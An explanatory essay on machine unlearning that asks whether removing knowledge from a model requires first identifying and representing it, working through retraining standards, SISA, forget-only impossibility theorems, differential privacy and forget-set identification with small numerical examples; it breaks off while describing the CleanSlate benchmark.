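# Whether machine unlearning can remove knowledge without first identifying and representing it

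## Machine unlearning and the argument that removal needs recognition

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that specified data, knowledge or behaviour no longer influences it, ideally without retraining the model from scratch. It has proved hard to do and to define. One difficulty seems more philosophical than technical, because a procedure that removes one thing and spares the rest must distinguish that thing from the rest, and whatever part of the procedure does this may have to retain some knowledge of it.

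### Models, weights and reasons for removal

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them and produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. During training, a program feeds it a great deal of text and adjusts the weights so that each passage becomes a little more probable. The developer can then discard the text and release the weights. Some passages survive in the weights nearly word for word, but even those aren't stored in an identifiable place. A database record can be deleted by finding its row, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that this doesn't work for a model, because nobody can cleanly locate a contained piece of information among the weights.

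Privacy was the first motive for machine unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, with exceptions. Lawyers still dispute whether it covers models already trained on that data. Copyright became a motive later, because newspapers and artists want their work removed from models that developers trained on it without permission. Some developers want to remove dangerous knowledge, such as help with biological weapons. Others want to remove the effects of bad data, and *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists examples poisoned by attackers, wrong labels and outdated facts. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) divides these motives into access revocation, where people want to withdraw what is theirs, and model correction, where the developer wants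 a better model. People who revoke access may demand proof of removal, while developers correcting a model can often accept a "good enough" result.

The aims of unlearning also differ. One is to remove the influence of particular data, such as a person's photographs. Another is to remove knowledge, such as how to build a particular weapon, which may have come from thousands of scattered documents. A third is to stop a behaviour, such as producing toxic language. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) reserve "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the supplied examples are a sample. They concede that a sample doesn't uniquely determine the concept, so something has to settle where the concept ends.

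Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, take the opposite approach and reserve "machine unlearning" for the removal of precisely specified data. They argue that other kinds of removal depend on somebody's policy. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Common usage follows neither proposal, and "unlearning" covers all of these cases.

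### The retraining standard, and a model made of three numbers

An unlearning procedure usually receives a forget set, which contains the examples it has to remove. The retain set contains the examples whose influence should stay. The retraining standard measures success by comparison with the model that training from scratch without the forget set would have produced, which few developers can afford to build.

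For example, a model might be trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 by taking their mean, which gives it a single weight, 5. If someone asks to have the 9 removed, the correct new weight is 3, the result of retraining on 2 and 4. Removing the 4 instead should give 5.5, and removing the 2 should give 6.5.

The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, and deleting the 9 should change it to 3. A procedure can compute the new mean without seeing the 2 or the 4. It multiplies 5 by the count of three to get 15, subtracts 9, and divides the remaining 6 by two. It needs the count because 1 and 9 also have a mean of 5, but deleting 9 from that pair should leave 1. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) constructs collisions of this kind, where different datasets produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion, for several standard learning methods.

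Exact unlearning fully meets the retraining standard. Since training a neural network involves chance (random starting weights, a random order of examples), the unlearned model and the retrained one must follow the same probability distribution. One scheme, SISA, does this by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining their outputs. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the model trained on it.

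Approximate unlearning asks for closeness. Yoon and colleagues write the general condition as

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le \tau$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the retrained one, $\mathcal{L}$ the distribution each follows, $\mathrm{Dist}$ some chosen measure of distance and $\tau$ the tolerance. With the three numbers, a procedure that returned 3.1 could pass at a tolerance of 0.1. A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much one person's data can show in a result. It requires, for every set $R$ of possible models,

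$$\Pr[\Theta_R\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta'\in R]+\delta$$

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, an observer can hardly tell which of the two procedures produced the model.

Unlearning in this sense can succeed without making a model fail on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". A model would predict "chair" for it only if it had trained on that photograph, so retraining without it should change the prediction. If the photograph removed is instead one correctly labelled cat among thousands, the retrained model will still predict "cat", because it learns that label from the others. Similarly, a model that is just the mean of 2, 4 and 9 stays at 5 when a 5 is added to the data and then deleted.

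The retraining standard also doesn't define the forget set, which is partly why Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks. A developer could retrain without every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still have to decide whether to exclude photographs of people in Spiderman costumes.

### Removal and suppression

In the strict sense, knowledge has been removed from a model when nobody can recover it more easily than they could teach it to the model afresh. Suppression only stops the model from expressing knowledge that its weights still hold. For example, a program might store 5, the mean of three numbers, when one of them, a 9, has to be removed. The mean of the other two is 3. If the program still stores 5 but prints 3, its output matches that of a program retrained without the 9, but the 9 has only been suppressed. Anyone who can read the stored 5 and knows how many numbers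 there were can subtract the new total, 6, from the old total, 15, and recover the 9.

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods for language models by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or suppress it. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set to make its text less probable, is intended to remove knowledge, while training a model to reply "I don't know" is intended to suppress it. Ren and colleagues review evidence that many removal methods work more like suppression. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports a similar result for image classifiers. It examines 12 methods and finds that, with most of them, steering a model's internal features restores much of the supposedly unlearned information.

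Whether removal or suppression is needed depends on the motive. A data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for a company that wants to stop its chatbot from discussing explosives. Removal also doesn't guarantee suppression. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model can still produce a phone number it never saw, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

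### The argument

The worry about recognition can be set out in four steps.

1. Selective removal must pick out its target from everything it spares.
2. Picking out a target requires representing it.
3. A representation of the target is retained knowledge of it.
4. So unlearning keeps what it removes.

Two published remarks come close to this. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter which blocks pictures of Spiderman must be able to identify Spiderman, and probably learned to do so from pictures of him. A developer might therefore clear him out of the model and still be unable to clear him out of the whole system. Liu considers simply instructing a language model to pretend that it has never heard of Harry Potter. That works best for things the model knows well, since it has to know them well to pretend convincingly. For the address of an obscure person the trick is close to self-defeating,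 as the instruction would have to contain the address. (The puzzle has an older human form, in which whatever represses a memory must apparently know which memory to repress.)

In both remarks, the recogniser, meaning whatever can tell the target from everything else, is inside or beside the model and runs every time someone uses the model. The premises don't require this, since they leave open who does the recognising, when it happens, and how much of the target the recogniser has to represent.

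Suppose a man asks a company to remove his posts on a medical forum from its model. He knows what the posts contain. An employee can find them by his account number without reading them. The algorithm receives the files and computes which changes to the weights would make them less probable. The model only has its weights changed. Premise 1 is true if the man, the employee, the algorithm or the model picks out the posts, but the alarming form of the conclusion is about the model alone.

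A removal request can also misidentify what the model has memorised, either by leaving out memorised passages or by including text that the model never memorised. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that unlearning text that was never memorised erases nothing and damages abilities the model was supposed to keep. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method in which the developer specifies only what to keep, and the procedure flattens the model's predictions on text that the model itself generates. One could call everything else the target, but this is an unusual way to identify one, and it is useless to someone who wants to remove only one man's posts.

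Premise 2 depends on what counts as representing. In the earlier list 2, 4, 9, the instructions "delete the third entry", "delete anything above 6" and "delete the 9" all remove the same number. "The third entry" is a pointer, which gives the number's location but no information about its value. "Anything above 6" is a boundary, which sorts cases correctly and carries some information about the target, though not its value. Only "the 9" contains the value itself.

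A working recogniser may rely on features unrelated to the knowledge it is meant to detect. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a detector that checks for hazardous computer security knowledge while the model is in use. Some of its false positives appear to come from a style of response that has little to do with security. If so, the detector was partly picking up a stylistic pattern in the data set.

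Premise 3 seems right for the full content but doubtful for an account number. It also needs to specify when and where something is retained, because this differs between methods. When a developer retrains from scratch, somebody recognises the unwanted documents before training and can then destroy the list, and the new model never holds any of it. A method that adjusts an existing model needs the forget set during the adjustment, but perhaps not afterwards. A filter or test-time detector has to stay in place for as long as the system operates.

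The conclusion has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that someone, at some point, had something that singled out the target, which is close to a truism. The strong reading is that the changed model still holds the content. Premise 1 is easiest to accept if anyone may identify the target by any means, while premise 3 is easiest to accept if the representation is rich and permanent, so the argument as stated may shift from the weak sense to the strong one. However, a particular method might need a detailed recogniser that stays in the weights, and the argument would hold for that method.

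### TOFU

Many experiments on these questions use TOFU (the Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes as the de facto standard for language models. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the dataset by having the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Because the authors are fictional, no model should have been trained on them before, and the experimenters control the only source of the knowledge. In a trial batch of 50, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and wrote books with "echoes" or "whispers" in the title, so the team then specified birthplaces, genres, parents' jobs and title words in advance.

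The experimenters then fine-tune an existing model, training it a little further on all the pairs. For Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, this raised the ROUGE score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set consists of the pairs about 2, 10 or 20 authors, or 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data. Because fine-tuning takes little compute, the experimenters can also build the reference that real developers lack, a model fine-tuned only on the authors in the retain set.

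The comparison rests on a "truth ratio", computed for each question in the forget set:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrase of the right answer}}$$

with the probabilities adjusted for the length of the answer. One question asks what Carmen Montenegro mainly writes. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording it used. A model that still favours the truth gets a low ratio. A statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) then compares the spread of ratios in the unlearned model with the spread in the reference model, and its p-value serves as the score for "forget quality". A high value means that the test can't tell the two apart. A separate "model utility" score combines performance on the retained authors, on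 real authors and on general facts about the world, in such a way that one very bad result drags the whole score down.

In the first tests, Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent and three related methods, with poor results. On the 1 per cent forget set, none reached a p-value of 0.05, so the test could still easily distinguish the unlearned models from the reference model. On larger forget sets, some reached high forget quality, but those models had become useless, and some answered with strings of repeated words. Gibberish can pass the truth-ratio test because a broken model assigns similar, tiny probabilities to right and wrong answers, so the benchmark also reports utility. Yoon and colleagues criticise several later papers for using TOFU without the reference model and counting a failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting, which rewards methods that only suppress the answer.

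TOFU also starts after much of the recognition is done. Maini and colleagues write that real unlearning has to find a forget set and then carry out the removal, and that their benchmark tests only the removal because it supplies the exact forget set. It also supplies the retain set, which they think is just as difficult to find in practice.

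## What a deletion procedure must be told

To test the premise that selective removal must identify its target, one can list all of a deletion procedure's inputs. If two requests require different results but give the procedure the same input, it will get at least one of them wrong.

A deletion procedure that receives only the trained model has the same input whichever data point is to be deleted. In the example of the mean, that input is 5, and the correct output is 6.5 after deleting 2, 5.5 after deleting 4, and 3 after deleting 9. A deterministic procedure would give the same output for all three requests, and a randomized one would draw its output from the same distribution each time. The output with the smallest worst-case error is 4.75, halfway between 3 and 6.5, which can be wrong by as much as 1.75. Leaving the model at 5 is only slightly worse, since that can be wrong by at most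 2.

So the premise holds, at least when different requests have different right answers. If the numbers were 5, 5 and 5, the procedure could ignore the request. But the identifying input can be very small. Identifying one record among a billion takes 30 bits, about as much as four characters of plain text. The input also doesn't have to describe the target. A procedure that receives 2 and 4 as the numbers to keep can compute 3 without receiving the 9, which is roughly the idea behind partially blind unlearning. Formal definitions tend to give the procedure more input. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026), for example, defines an unlearning algorithm as a function of the whole training set, the forget set and the trained model. Since the algorithm already receives the whole training set, a list of row numbers could replace the forget set.

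### Deleting by row number

Retraining from scratch needs only the row number of the record to be deleted. To drop record three, a program skips that row and trains on the others, so it never reads the deleted record's content.

The row number identifies a record only because the company kept the table. Once the company erases that row, the number no longer refers to anything, but the company must keep the rest of the table to handle the next request. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, consider this storage a privacy drawback of retraining, because thieves can steal training data that a company stores indefinitely.

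Retraining is also slow, and SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) reduces the work by training separate models on separate parts of the data. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) call these parts shards and cut each one into slices. The models exchange no updates. Each model trains on the first slice, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and the program saves the weights before adding each new slice. To delete a record, the provider looks up its shard and slice, restores the weights saved just before that slice was added, and trains onward without the record. The system predicts by majority vote of the models.

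Here too the provider needs only the record's location, though that location must now include the point at which the record entered training. Anything else that learned from the record would need the same treatment. Bourtoule and colleagues considered adding a controller, another model that learns which of the separate models to trust, but decided against it because it improved accuracy only modestly and the provider might have to retrain it after a deletion.

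With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and 18 deletions from a dataset of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection with 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, because each model had too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points. Sharding also stops saving time once there are about three times as many deletions as shards, because few shards are then unaffected.

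A provider that can guess who will ask for deletion can reduce retraining by grouping the records accordingly. Bourtoule and colleagues tried this for an imaginary company operating in several countries, where differing laws made people in some countries more likely to request deletion. The provider then has to sort people before training by how likely they are to ask, not by what their records contain. Grouping matters even more for removing a whole category, which is the aim of *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026). The category's label can identify the records to remove, but random sharding would scatter them across every shard, so every model would need retraining.

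SISA's deletion is exact in the sense that it gives the same result as a SISA system that never had the deleted record. For example, suppose SISA splits the records 2, 4, 9 and 5 into {2, 4} and {9, 5}, then averages the two means, 3 and 7, to get 5. Deleting the 9 changes the second mean to 5 and the average to 4. The ordinary mean of 2, 4 and 5 is about 3.67, but 4 is correct here because a SISA system that never had the 9 would also give 4.

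However, the proof in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) that SISA-style training is exact assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the published models. For requests that do, the paper uses a modified version that draws each shard independently of the others. People might well delete their data because of what a published model revealed about them, and *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) shows that even full retraining may then fail to protect a deleted record. For example, suppose a company's model is the mean of 2, 4 and a secret number, and the owner of the 4 has announced that he will withdraw if the mean is above 4. The secret number is 9, so the mean is 5 and he withdraws. Then the owner of the 9 withdraws too, and the company retrains on the 2 alone. Someone who sees only this last model, but knew the first two numbers and the announcement, can infer from the absence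 of the 4 that the secret number was above 6, even though the company removed the 9 correctly.

### Subtracting a record from stored sums

Some learning methods can delete a record without going back to the others. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, consider methods that use the training data only through a few sums:

$$\text{model}=\text{Learn}\Big(\sum_i g_1(x_i),\ \sum_i g_2(x_i),\ \ldots,\ \sum_i g_m(x_i)\Big)$$

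Each $g$ is a fixed function of one record $x_i$. The developer saves the sums with the model. To delete a record $x_p$, a program subtracts $g_1(x_p)$ from the first sum, $g_2(x_p)$ from the second and so on, and runs Learn again. The result is identical to retraining without $x_p$, because retraining would produce the same sums.

The earlier correction of the mean from 5 to 3 used two such sums, the total and the count. A simple malware detector can be corrected in the same way. If 10 of the 40 malicious programs in its training data contain a certain code fragment, it estimates the chance of finding that fragment in malware as 10/40. Deleting one of the ten changes the estimate to 9/39. Cao and Yang applied the method to a copy of Zozzle, a detector for malicious JavaScript, by changing less than one per cent of the detector's code. Retraining took more than a day, while subtraction took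 under a second and gave the same predictions.

Unlike retraining, subtraction requires the content of the record being deleted. A program that has only the instruction "drop record three" can't subtract a 9 from the total. But subtraction needs none of the other records, and the program can discard the 9 after subtracting it, provided nobody has kept the old total, which would reveal the 9 when compared with the new one. Chourasia and Shah warn that procedures that save partial computations can leak deleted information over a series of published models.

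Neural networks fit this form less neatly. Their training takes many steps, and the sums at each step depend on the weights that the previous step produced. Removing a record from the first step therefore changes the weights from which every later step should have started. Cao and Yang suggest subtracting the record from the last step's sums and then continuing to train on the remaining records until the model settles. For a detector of malicious PDF files, this took 2.4 rounds on average, compared with 42 for retraining. The result is correct if the method can settle in only one place, or if ordinary training could have begun from the new starting point. But this approach requires the retained records again, and Bourtoule and colleagues object that for deep networks the error can grow without limit unless training takes few steps. Ullah and Arora (2023), in *From Adaptive Query Release to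 Machine Unlearning*, later extended efficient deletion to some methods that choose their sums step by step, though they lose more accuracy as deletion is made more efficient.

### When the model and the forget set are not enough

The mean is easy to correct because the program saved the count. Radić and colleagues study forget-only unlearning, in which the procedure receives only the trained model and the forget set. It has no retained records, training logs or stored sums unless the model itself contains them.

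Suppose a program learns the lowest effective dose of a drug by taking the smallest dose that worked in a trial. It returns 3 for both {3, 5, 9} and {3, 8, 9}. If the patient who took dose 3 withdraws, the right answer becomes 5 in the first trial and 8 in the second. But a forget-only procedure receives the same model, 3, and the same forget set, {3}, in both cases, so it can't determine the new answer even though it has all the data to be forgotten.

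Radić and colleagues call such a collision a shared-deletion example. The original models need only be nearly the same, as long as the right answers after deletion are at least a distance $\Delta$ apart. In the drug trials, $\Delta$ is 3.

An approximate standard might seem to leave a way out. Radić and colleagues use one based on Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

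$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\int\Big(\frac{dP}{dQ}\Big)^{\alpha}dQ,\qquad \alpha>1$$

$P$ is the distribution of models the procedure returns when it deletes the forget set from the original model, and $Q$ is the distribution it returns when it starts from the retrained model and has nothing to delete. The procedure runs on the retrained model too so that it can add the same kind of noise in both cases. The Rényi divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is zero when the two are identical, and infinite when $P$ can produce a model that $Q$ never would. Rényi unlearning requires the divergence to be at most $\varepsilon$ in both directions, for every dataset and every permitted request.

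A procedure that returned 7 for every input would satisfy this perfectly, with $\varepsilon = 0$. Radić and colleagues therefore add a utility condition, which requires that, when there is nothing to delete, the procedure usually return a model close to the one it received.

In the drug trials, suppose that when the procedure has nothing to delete, it moves a model by more than 1 at most one time in a hundred. Starting from the retrained model, it will then return a value between 4 and 6 at least 99 per cent of the time for the first trial, and between 7 and 9 equally often for the second. But when it is asked to delete the 3, the procedure has the same input in both trials, so it must draw from the same distribution. That distribution would have to lie almost entirely between 4 and 6 and also almost entirely between 7 and 9.

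Theorem 3.1 turns this into a lower limit on $\varepsilon$. Let $N$ be the number of datasets that collide on the same model, and let $u$ be the chance of landing outside the right neighbourhood when there is nothing to delete. Since the neighbourhoods don't overlap, the probabilities of landing in them can't add up to more than 1. For exact collisions, this gives two limits, both of which apply:

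$$\varepsilon\ge\log N+\frac{1}{\gamma}\log(1-u),\qquad \varepsilon\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{N-1}{N}-\log u,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}$$

With two trials, $u = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 2$, the first limit is about 0.67 and the second about 3.2, so a tight guarantee such as $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is impossible. The second limit grows without bound as $u$ shrinks, so a procedure that is more faithful when there is nothing to delete has a worse guarantee when there is.

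Such collisions occur in ordinary methods. The medians of {−10, 0, 0} and {0, 0, 10} are both 0, but deleting both zeros leaves −10 in the first case and 10 in the second. Radić and colleagues also prove that collisions exist for any method that minimises the number of training errors, as long as a limited number of examples can single out each rule it could learn. Their construction fills the forget set with enough examples of one rule to outweigh all the other records. When those examples are deleted, the method learns whichever other rule the remaining records support.

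The support-vector machine, a standard classifier, gives the most extreme result. In its simplest form, it separates two classes of points with the line through the origin that leaves the widest gap between them. Radić and colleagues construct two datasets that share one point and produce exactly the same line. Once the shared point is deleted, the correct lines for the two datasets are perpendicular. The classifier stores its line as a vector that is longer when the gap is narrower, so moving the points closer to the origin can make the two correct vectors arbitrarily far apart. It follows that no forget-only procedure with non-trivial utility can offer a fixed, finite $\varepsilon$ for all datasets, even if it only ever has to delete one point.

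Forget-only unlearning is still possible for some learners. If a model contained a copy of its training data, the deletion procedure could look up the retained records and retrain on them. The impossibility applies to models that have discarded information needed for the correction.

### How much the model has to store

How much would a model have to keep? Radić and colleagues answer with mutual information, written $I(M;S)$, which is the number of bits that the model $M$ reveals about the dataset $S$ when $S$ is drawn at random from some known range of possibilities. The forget-only procedure has to find the right answer to each request from the request and the model. Whatever the request doesn't supply must therefore come from the model:

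$$I(M;S)\ \gtrsim\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}H\big(W_i\mid W_1,\ldots,W_{i-1},\,U_1,\ldots,U_i\big)\;-\;K\cdot\text{error}$$

Here $U_1,\ldots,U_K$ are possible requests, $W_i$ is the retrained model for request $i$, and $H$ measures how uncertain $W_i$ remains for someone who has seen the requests so far and the right answers to the earlier ones. Conditioning on the earlier answers avoids double counting, since many requests might reveal the same next-lowest dose. The last term allows for approximate unlearning.

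Suppose the program that returns the lowest successful dose has $n$ records and $N$ possible doses. Radić and colleagues divide the doses into $n$ equal bins and place one record at random in each. The ordinary model reveals the position of one record within its bin, which is $\log(N/n)$ bits. But deletion requests can remove the lowest successful dose, the lowest two, the lowest three, and so on, and each request exposes a new record whose position the model has to supply. Supporting deletions of up to $m$ records therefore takes on the order of $m\log(N/n)$ bits, provided $n$ is at least $2m$. With 1,000 records and 1,024,000 possible doses, the ordinary model carries 10 bits about the data, but it would need roughly 1,000 bits to support deletions of up to 100 records.

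In the trial {3, 5, 9}, a model that must handle any two withdrawals has to store the whole list. Storing the lowest $m+1$ successful doses is always enough, because $m$ deletions can't remove them all. But the model is then no longer a single number, and Radić and colleagues note that the extra information may require a different kind of output.

The ridge regression example is even starker. Ridge regression fits a coefficient to each category of record, and in the example's datasets each category has equal numbers of records labelled +1 and −1. Every coefficient is therefore zero, whatever the size of the categories, and the fitted model is the same for all these datasets. If one record labelled +1 is then deleted and the method's penalty is 1, the coefficient for that category should become −1/2 if the category had one pair of records, −1/4 if it had two and −1/6 if it had three. The model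 would have to keep the counts, which take about 158 bits for 800 records when the allowance for error is negligible.

A model that has to forget on request may therefore have to store more about its training data than an ordinary one. This is awkward for privacy, but it gives little support to the argument that unlearning keeps what it removes. In the drug trial, the missing information was the 5 or the 8, which belong to the retain set. The 3 came from the forget set, and the theorems don't require the corrected model to keep it. But the person who supplied the 5 may withdraw next, so the model has to store records that it may later have to delete.

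### Limiting every record's influence in advance

A deletion procedure doesn't have to tell requests apart if they all have nearly the same right answer. Differentially private training meets this condition because its learning method satisfies the inequality from the approximate standard for any two datasets that differ in one person's record. For small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, training with or without that record gives almost the same distribution of models, so the company can return the model unchanged when the person asks for deletion. Huang and Canonne prove that this procedure, which ignores the request, meets the approximate standard for unlearning.

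This approach requires adding noise, which makes the result less accurate. Suppose the numbers in the example must lie between 0 and 10. Removing one of three can shift their mean by up to 3.3. To hide such a shift at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the standard method adds random noise with an average size of about 33, which makes the result useless. With a million numbers, one removal shifts the mean by at most 0.00001, and noise of about 0.0001 is enough. Huang and Canonne stress that the company has already accepted this loss of accuracy in exchange for not having to act later.

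The protection also weakens as deletions accumulate. When $\delta$ is zero, changing $k$ records raises the permitted ratio of probabilities from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, a property called group privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ratio is about 1.1 for one record and about 148 for fifty. A model could then be up to 148 times as likely with the fifty records as without them, so returning the model unchanged no longer guarantees much. Someone also has to decide before training what counts as one record. If the man who posted on a medical forum wrote forty posts and each counts as a separate record, the ratio for deleting all of them is about 55.

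Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, found that differentially private learning in general guarantees only about $n/\sqrt{d}$ deletions, where $n$ is the number of records and $d$ the number of weights. Huang and Canonne worked out the limit more exactly for convex problems, a class that is much simpler than neural networks. Up to a constant factor it is

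$$m\approx\frac{n\,\varepsilon\,a}{\sqrt{d\,\log(1/\delta)}}$$

where $a$ is the loss of accuracy that the company will accept. With a million records, 10,000 weights, $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta$ at one in a million and $a = 0.1$, this gives about 270 deletions if one ignores the constant. They also show that for some problems of this kind no procedure can do better without saved information about the training data, even if it reads the forget set. In the worst case, then, knowing exactly what to remove gains a forget-only procedure almost nothing over ignoring the request.

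Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept differential privacy as unlearning, because it leaves a deleted record with a small influence on the model and they want it to have none. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to zero would remove the influence, but the model would then learn nothing from its data. Their objection is sound if a person is entitled to complete erasure. If the aim is to stop anyone learning much about the person from the model, a small enough $\varepsilon$ achieves it without finding the record.

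### Methods that judge forgetting by behaviour

Several practical methods use only the model and the forget set, and good results have been reported for them. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) make slightly noisy copies of each forget example, then adjust the weights so that the model's output differs as little as possible between the example and its copies. They reason that if the output for an example is very different from the output for its near neighbours, the model has probably memorised that example. If the example is one of a million black cats in the dataset, the model's output is already similar for its near neighbours, so the method changes the model little, as would retraining without that cat.

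In one test, Foster and colleagues removed a whole class of pictures from a small image classifier and found no statistically significant difference between its uncertainty about those pictures and that of a retrained classifier. The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it covers one measure of behaviour on one dataset, while Rényi unlearning compares the full distributions of models for every dataset and every request. Radić and colleagues accept that forget-only methods can work when the request is easy, training is stable around the model, something else stands in for the retained data, or the test is weaker than comparison with retraining. They leave open whether today's large networks, which memorise a good deal, already hold the information a forget-only procedure would need.

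The theorems also assume that someone has already chosen the forget set. Suppose fifty documents state the same fact and a removal request lists ten of them. A model retrained without those ten can still learn the fact from the other forty. Row numbers, stored sums and extra memory can help delete the listed documents, but they don't help anyone find the rest.

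## From a removal request to a forget set

People who want something removed from a model rarely name training examples. A songwriter might ask a company to stop its chatbot from reciting her song, or a man might want it to remove whatever its model knows about him. Neither has seen the training data, but an unlearning algorithm needs examples, so somebody has to turn the request into a forget set. Most benchmarks, including TOFU, skip this step.

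### Finding the training examples behind a prediction

D’Angelo, Gullo and Stilo (2025), in *The forget-set identification problem*, let people make a request by supplying examples of what they want forgotten. For instance, the man could send the company some recent photographs of himself, which don't have to be in the training data. These form the unwanted set, $D_u$. The company supplies a wanted set, $D_w$, of examples for which the model's predictions should stay the same. The task is to find the forget set $D_f$, within the training set $D$, that solves

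$$\max_{D_f\subseteq D}\ \sigma\big(M_D,\,M_{D\setminus D_f},\,D_w\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|M_{D\setminus D_f}(u)-M_D(u)\big|\ge T\ \text{ for every } u\in D_u$$

Here $M_D$ is the original model and $M_{D\setminus D_f}$ is the model retrained without the forget set. The function $\sigma$ measures how similar their predictions are on the wanted set, and the threshold $T$ sets how much each unwanted prediction has to change. For a classifier, any change of category is enough.

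The retraining standard works in the opposite direction, starting from a forget set and accepting whatever predictions result. When the company starts from an unwanted set that includes an ordinary photograph of a cat, it has to keep removing other cat photographs from the training data until the model stops calling that one a cat.

Testing every possible forget set is out of the question, because a training set of $n$ examples has $2^n$ subsets and each test requires retraining. D’Angelo and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. They therefore estimate the effect of a removal without retraining. Their method gives each training example $t$ an impact score $\alpha(t,z)$, an estimate of how much $t$ contributes to the model's prediction for $z$. An optimisation program then solves

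$$\min\ \sum_{t\in D}\sum_{w\in D_w} b_t\,\alpha(t,w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t\in D} b_t\,\alpha(t,u)\ge T\ \text{ for every } u\in D_u$$

where $b_t$ is 1 if $t$ goes into the forget set and 0 if it doesn't, and $T$ is now a threshold for the total impact.

Suppose three training photographs, A, B and C, have impacts of 6, 5 and 4 on an unwanted photograph and 5, 1 and 1 on a wanted one, and the threshold is 9. The program chooses to remove B and C, which have a total impact of 9 on the unwanted photograph and only 2 on the wanted one. It leaves A in the training set, even though A has the largest impact on the unwanted photograph, because removing A would do more damage to the wanted one.

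One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. The unwanted set held 1,000 pictures from one category, and the wanted set held 1,000 from the others. After retraining without the chosen forget set, predictions changed for 99.9 per cent of the unwanted pictures and stayed the same for 96.5 per cent of the wanted ones. Removing the training pictures that most resembled the unwanted ones, pixel by pixel, changed only 55.4 per cent of the unwanted predictions and preserved only 65.7 per cent of the wanted ones. The task was harder when the wanted set also included pictures from the unwanted category, and the method then changed 69.5 per cent of the unwanted predictions and preserved 91 per cent of the wanted ones.

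However, the forget sets in the easier test averaged 19,266 pictures, and each CIFAR-10 category has only 6,000, so on average at least 13,000 of the removed pictures came from other categories. Deleting the whole category by its label would almost certainly have changed every unwanted prediction with a much smaller forget set. Most requests, including the man's, don't correspond to a label. But the result suggests that a forget set can have the right effect on predictions and still contain a lot of data that nobody asked to remove.

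The method also needs a score for every pairing of a training example with a wanted or unwanted example, or almost 100 million scores for CIFAR-10. Language models can train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) describes estimating influence at that scale as an open challenge. The paper examines what happens when a company searches the text instead.

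### The corpus footprint of a song

Jha and colleagues built a benchmark, CleanSlate, from 4,616 songs in the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Each request lists up to 50 of these works that a model should stop reproducing word for word. The model should still be able to recite the others and answer questions about all the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

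To measure what a model can recite, they cut each work into overlapping windows of 200 characters. They give the model the first 100 characters, $x$, and compute the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100, $z$:

$$p_z=\prod_{t=1}^{|z|}p(z_t\mid x,\,z_1,\ldots,z_{t-1})$$

where $z_t$ is the $t$-th token of the continuation. A window counts as extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.001, so someone who tried a thousand times would get the passage about once. If the continuation has 25 tokens, a probability of about 0.76 for each is enough. Jha and colleagues include a work in the requests for a particular model only if at least 5 per cent of its windows are extractable from that model.

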